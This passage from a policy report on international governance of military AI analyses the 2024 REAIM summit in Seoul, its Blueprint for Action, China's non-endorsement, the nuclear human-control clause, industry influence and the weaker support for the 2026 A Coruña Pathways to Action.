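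Speakers also disagreed about experimentation. At the panel Rosen chaired, run by the Carnegie Council and an Oxford research institute, Paul Lyons argued that responsible AI requires rapid trials in controlled conditions. Lyons, a former US Navy captain, works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. He saw a race in which "the first mover will assign those values". At Utrecht University's panel on innovation, participants warned that experimentation may produce more innovation but not settle when an armed force should use it.

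A rival government can follow Lyons's reasoning and speed up too. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University put the duty of restraint first. She argued that governments have already accepted limits on force in the UN Charter and humanitarian law, so they must also create conditions in which they can respect those limits. She called for a "coalition of the obligated" rather than of the willing. Kenneth Payne of King's College London was less hopeful. He observed that it is easy to produce statements of concern when discussing norms but hard to get any further.

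The most practical proposals concerned secrecy. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser at the US National Security Council, argued that transparency creates trust, which can help armed forces adopt AI faster. Rosen suggested that governments publish redacted versions of their policies on AI in decisions about force, collect case studies, and agree on how existing law applies to particular uses. Governments could do all of this without a treaty, but they would probably redact the uses that most concern outsiders.

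On a panel sponsored by the British government, Rosen discussed how AI might make a crisis worse. She told Just Security that an AI-based warning system might fail to distinguish a show of resolve from a deliberate escalation. A government that trusted an AI forecast of an attack months away might strike first and cite self-defence. A state might also deny responsibility for an attack by claiming that hackers had tampered with its systems. Even allies could find joint operations harder if they interpreted the law differently, as the United States and European countries had over drone strikes. These scenarios were hypothetical, and Rosen cautioned against generalising about AI and escalation.

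### Unofficial talks between China and the United States

Two sessions on the second day brought Chinese researchers together with Western companies and UN staff. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and Microsoft hosted one that morning to present their Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. They had launched it in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, and it met again from 4 to 6 September, days before the summit, according to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024). UNIDIR had asked the Bellagio participants, who came mainly from industry and research, to review how armed forces and others were using AI in security and defence and to identify subjects that needed specific guidance.

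Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, gave the keynote speech. She described a dialogue on AI and international security that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to CISS, she argued that unofficial talks give China and the United States a place to build trust and find common ground. Participants in such talks do not speak for their governments, so they can test ideas without committing anyone to them, but their agreements are not binding.

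At noon Xiao chaired the Tsinghua centre's own session, on AI security and governance in the military domain. The speakers came from UNIDIR, the American AI company Anthropic, the Center for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in conflicts, and universities in China and the United States. They discussed AI's risks to international security and how to reduce them and build trust. According to CISS's summary, they said the risks came from the technology, its applications and human beings, and wanted governments, international organisations, researchers and companies to take part in governance. CISS did not attribute views to individual speakers, so it is unclear from the summary what Anthropic's representative argued or whether the Chinese and American participants disagreed.

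Later that day China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, but the unofficial contacts continued. UNIDIR (2026) reported that it met the Tsinghua centre again at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, and discussed the centre's dialogue with Brookings and ways to build confidence. The Chinese and US governments took up AI at a presidential summit in September 2026, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) describes progress there and plans for further dialogue. The earlier unofficial talks may have helped officials prepare, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

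### Companies as advisers and sellers

While panels discussed restraint, South Korean companies showed military technology in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. HD Hyundai displayed a model of Tenebris, an uncrewed vessel it was developing with the American software company Palantir. The vessel was to be 17 metres long, weigh 14 tons and carry out reconnaissance near enemy lines, according to The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* (2024). HD Hyundai would supply the autonomous navigation, and Palantir would supply the AI that managed the mission. Visitors could try the command system in virtual reality.

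Korea Aerospace Industries and the state-run Agency for Defense Development exhibited uncrewed air and land combat systems. Models of the KF-21, South Korea's new fighter jet, were also on display. Foreign Minister Cho and Defence Minister Kim toured the exhibition and, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, watched a robot explore autonomously.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs openly acknowledged that the companies used the summit to deepen their understanding of responsible AI and "to promote their products and technologies" to foreign visitors. HD Hyundai welcomed the chance to show its vessel to senior foreign and defence officials, some of whom might later influence purchases.

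Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the ICRC, objected that experts inside the summit were measuring progress on governance in years while companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" that needed rules. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR said many countries might refuse to take part if the process moved too fast. His concern was reasonable for a forum that depends on voluntary support, but it gave buyers no reason to delay purchases until rules were agreed.

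Companies have a strong claim to join the discussion. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that their design choices shape a military system long before anyone deploys it. This supports Cho's argument that states cannot write workable rules alone. Many states have similarly argued at the UN that companies can help make rules technically realistic and put them into practice.

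In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept these benefits but warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules that apply to them. States have insisted that the final decisions are theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. A government must know enough to set the terms on which companies take part and to assess what they tell it.

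Microsoft co-hosted the roundtable session in Seoul. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) disclosed that the company also helped fund the UNIDIR programme that wrote a policy brief for the summit. Eight governments, including South Korea, funded the same programme. In February 2026 UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators. None of this proves undue influence, and guidelines written without any company might have had no effect. But UNIDIR met with industry behind closed doors before the launch, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell technical advice from lobbying.

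Critics doubt that voluntary commitments will last. *When algorithms go to war*, a report Privacy International wrote with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that technology and arms companies are merging into a new military-industrial complex and have abandoned their own ethical limits. That is a reason not to rely on companies' promises, but their knowledge is still needed.

Governments would be less dependent on companies if they could test the products themselves. They need to know how well their own soldiers perform with a system, not just the algorithm's accuracy, which a vendor can easily advertise. But according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, the Pentagon has since sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm, which makes it harder to establish that AI-equipped systems work as promised.

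## Why 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action and others did not

Governments that endorsed the Blueprint for Action promised very little. The document has 20 points in three parts, which follow the themes of the plenary sessions: international peace and security (points 1 to 6), responsible use (7 to 12) and future governance (13 to 20). The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces the text as South Korea released it.

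### What the endorsers promised

All 20 points share an introductory clause in which the endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including states, companies and universities, to do what follows. Each point then opens with a verb, and the choice of verb matters because to recognise something is to accept that it is the case, to affirm is to declare support for a principle, and to commit is to promise future conduct.

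Only three of the Blueprint's points begin with the word "commit". Under point 10, states commit to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on measures such as rigorous testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training. Under point 16, they commit to cooperating on capacity-building to help countries with less expertise, and under point 20, to continuing the dialogue. A government that endorsed the Blueprint could therefore meet its commitment on testing by continuing to discuss it, even if it tested nothing.

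Two points begin with "affirm": military AI should not undermine peace and security (point 1), and states must develop and use it in accordance with international law (point 7), which already binds them. The points that use "recognize" mostly describe benefits and risks. Point 4 is the most useful of these because, unlike the 2023 Call to Action, it lists the uses that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

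The Blueprint's most specific statements use softer verbs. In point 5 the endorsers "stress" that AI must not help anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch itself to the warning and intelligence systems a leader would rely on. The wording closely resembles the nuclear provision that the United States had dropped from its Political Declaration.

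Under point 9c, endorsers acknowledge that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI, and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the software for a mistake, but doesn't settle whether the commander, the operator or the official who approved the purchase must answer for it. Under point 9f, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. One officer described spending 20 seconds on a target in Gaza, which is hardly enough time to do that.

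Point 11 encourages states to develop procedures for legal reviews and to adopt confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other. RSIS rated legal reviews among the Blueprint's most important subjects but noted that only a few countries can conduct them. AI is also harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology, not a physical object that inspectors can count.

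The Blueprint for Action stresses in point 12 that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research, development, experimentation and innovation and does "not hamper" them. This is doubtful as a general claim, since any serious testing requirement would delay some systems. But it reassured armed forces and manufacturers, and made the document easier to endorse for a government that was buying AI as fast as it could.

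### The case for endorsing

The Readable named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia among the endorsers, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) added Ukraine, France and Germany.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, argued that the Blueprint went further than the document from The Hague. In *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, a Reuters report by Joyce Lee, he said the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action". He mentioned the kinds of risk assessment that governments should make. The Blueprint barely supports him on this, since its introduction mentions that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed" but none of its points describes how to assess them.

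Brekelmans argued more convincingly, in a post on X that DW quoted, that principles and agreements were necessary "to confront countries that break rules". A government can cite an agreed principle against another government even if no court would enforce it. But this pressure works best on states that have endorsed the principle, and Brekelmans accepted that "we will never have the whole world on board". He called dealing with those who do not comply "a complicated dilemma".

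Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, who feared that a faster process would drive countries away, called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward". On this view, wide support required weak verbs. Even so, the number of endorsers rose only from 57 to 61, and China dropped out.

### Who declined, and what China said

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the number of endorsers but not their names, so identifying the roughly 30 governments that attended but declined to endorse requires other sources. China's decision is well documented. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that India and Israel also attended without signing. Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* also counted Israel among those that refused, but it wrongly counted Russia as a participant, so it is weak confirmation. The evidence on India is even weaker,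 and neither publication gave a reason for either government's decision.

Most of the 30 or so states that did not endorse the Blueprint were presumably not major military powers. RSIS reported in January 2025 that only three Southeast Asian states, Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, had endorsed it. For many of the others, caution or a shortage of officials working on the subject may be a better explanation than rivalry.

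China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma told the summit that all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent in their military use of AI, respect others' security concerns and avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also encouraged risk assessment, personnel training and "graded and specialized management", which presumably means stricter controls for riskier systems. Nearly all of this is compatible with the Blueprint, which lists miscalculation and arms races among the risks and training among the measures to discuss.

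The day after the summit, a television reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, about the country's participation. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024) records her answer. She cited the Global Initiative for AI Governance, a set of proposals President Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023, and listed the principles the delegation had presented: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She said other parties had recognised these well, but she did not mention the Blueprint. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping China's refusal, but did not deny or explain it.

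Every explanation of China's decision is therefore an inference. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggested two. Some observers suspected that China wanted to integrate AI into its forces as quickly as possible and avoid frameworks that might slow this down, particularly when US restrictions already limited its access to advanced chips. The foundation also thought China preferred UN-led arrangements to agreements it saw as Western-dominated. China had told the ministerial roundtable about its own initiative, and it had sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024.

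The first suggestion is weak, because a text with so few commitments would barely have hindered China. The second fits China's statements better, but it doesn't explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, at a summit that the same two governments initiated.

Two passages that were new in 2024 may help explain why China did not endorse the Blueprint. Point 19 acknowledges a list of related initiatives that includes the US Political Declaration but not Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Point 6 supports "robust control and security measures" to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. It adds that these measures should not undermine equitable access to AI outside the military domain, but China, which is under American chip restrictions, could still read it as an endorsement of export controls. No Chinese official has publicly cited either passage.

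### Was the nuclear clause the obstacle?

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) presented China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint mainly as a refusal to promise human control over nuclear weapons. This is plausible because China had endorsed a 2023 document with no nuclear clause, and the Blueprint included one.

Two months later, however, Xi accepted something close to the clause. He and President Joe Biden met in November 2024 on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Lima, and agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but RSIS thought the public statement still carried weight. China evidently did not object to the basic principle.

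It may still have objected to the Blueprint's broader version. If an AI system analyses satellite and radar data and reports incoming missiles, and a president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the Lima statement. Point 5 would also require human control and involvement in the analysis, because it informs the decision. A government that wanted to automate part of its early-warning system could therefore accept the Lima statement but resist Point 5.

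Later events count against the nuclear explanation, though they don't exclude it. The closing document of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, contains no nuclear clause, and China declined to endorse it too. If the clause had been China's only objection to the Blueprint, its removal should have brought China back, unless other objections had arisen by then.

Supporters also seem to have given up little by endorsing the clause. The United States, the United Kingdom and France all have nuclear weapons and endorsed it in Seoul. But when the General Assembly voted in 2025 on resolution 80/23, which addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The resolution differed from the clause, so these three governments did not necessarily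 contradict themselves. Still, their votes suggest they were less willing to accept outside scrutiny than the headlines about point 5 implied.

In November 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen. Only the American side has described it in any detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons.

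The understanding covers far more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, but it is vaguer. A person who approves hundreds of targets in an afternoon counts as "involved", and each government can decide for itself what counts as a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (Global Times, 2026) shows that a Chinese spokesperson had referred in July to a consensus between the two leaders on AI, but he gave no details.

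The two statements make it unlikely that China rejected the Blueprint over the principle of human control itself. China has been willing to accept that principle in brief, unsigned understandings with the United States, but less willing to accept it in a longer text that other governments drafted.

### Whether a non-binding text is worth having

In January 2025, RSIS argued that the Blueprint offered no guidance on implementation, had no institution to support it, and could not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources. It proposed working groups, each led by one of the five host governments, and financial contributions from endorsers to expand the work of REAIM's Global Commission of experts. It also suggested making the regional consultations of early 2024 permanent.

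Governments followed up mostly through the United Nations. In November 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution led by the Netherlands and South Korea that incorporated key ideas from REAIM. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239, asking the Secretary-General for a report, and states submitted their views for it. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, which called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, due in June 2026.

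The UN process has an advantage over REAIM because every member state can take part, including Russia. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either, and they provide for reports and informal exchanges rather than the funding and working groups that RSIS wanted.

Cho had told the closing session that the Global Commission would return in 2025 with recommendations. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared that September. RSIS counted five core recommendations:

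- base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law;
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise nuclear weapons under human control;
- establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- create a central network of experts to help countries build their capacity.

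The A Coruña document reflects the first two, which governments can carry out at home, but omits the other three, which would have required a treaty or a new institution. RSIS's complaint about resources therefore still applied after the third summit.

The Blueprint did give later negotiators something to build on. In A Coruña they produced the Pathways to Action, whose text REAIM published with 28 numbered paragraphs. It is also non-binding and also takes the form of an invitation, but on most subjects it is more specific:

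| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Commit to further discussion | Promote robust testing and include requirements in procurement |
| Legal reviews | Encourage the development of procedures | Conduct reviews, consistent with existing obligations |
| Risk assessment | A general need to assess risks | Consider assessments before deployment and update them regularly |
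| Decision-support systems | Recognise them as a possible high-impact use | Emphasise that they should support, not replace, human judgement |
| Nuclear weapons | Stress human control over actions that inform and execute decisions on their use | No mention |

The Pathways also includes audit trails, incident reporting and a national official to coordinate responsible use. An auditor or a parliament could check whether an armed force had adopted these measures, but could hardly check a commitment to further discussion. A weak document can therefore be worth having, but only if governments later endorse a stronger one.

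### Falling support in A Coruña

The third summit, originally planned for the second half of 2025, took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending (41 percent) endorsed its Pathways at the time, compared with about two-thirds of the governments in Seoul, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 endorsers later that month, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had reached 45 by mid-2026. Neither the United States nor China is on that list.

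The 45 endorsers on the Spanish list include all five governments that hosted the Seoul summit, as well as Ukraine and Pakistan. Roughly two-thirds are European, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, are absent. Brunei, one of the Blueprint's three Southeast Asian endorsers, is also missing. Late endorsements may still narrow the gap with the Blueprint's 61, but the forum has lost its most powerful member and some of its geographical range.

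Delegates gave Waldersee several reasons, including tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries reluctant to sign any joint agreement. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation supports Persi Paoli's warning in Seoul, but both causes were present at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in the figures. RSIS also said that the process had lost momentum because of the delay.

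Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each goes ahead to gain an advantage if the other holds back and to avoid falling behind if it does not. A voluntary text does not change this calculation much, because neither side can verify that the other is complying. The information exchanges and visits to facilities that the Pathways encourages might help a little, but governments offer them only where they judge it "consistent with national security".

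Some observers blamed the new UN discussions for drawing governments away from REAIM. RSIS rejected this explanation because REAIM's two founders had also sponsored the UN resolutions, which shows that they did not intend the two processes to compete. A foreign ministry with a small staff might still decide that a UN vote made endorsing another document unnecessary.

In February 2026 RSIS was unsure whether a fourth summit would take place, and advised that any future meeting should focus on implementation instead of another closing document. Kenya became the host that June. The fourth summit is due in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, and *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (Kenya Ministry of Defence, 2026) announced it as the first REAIM summit in Africa. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, reported that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo,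 promised a focus on "practical implementation" through capacity-building and institutional readiness. Manoj Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, wrote that the hosts would have to address what REAIM offers that other international forums do not.
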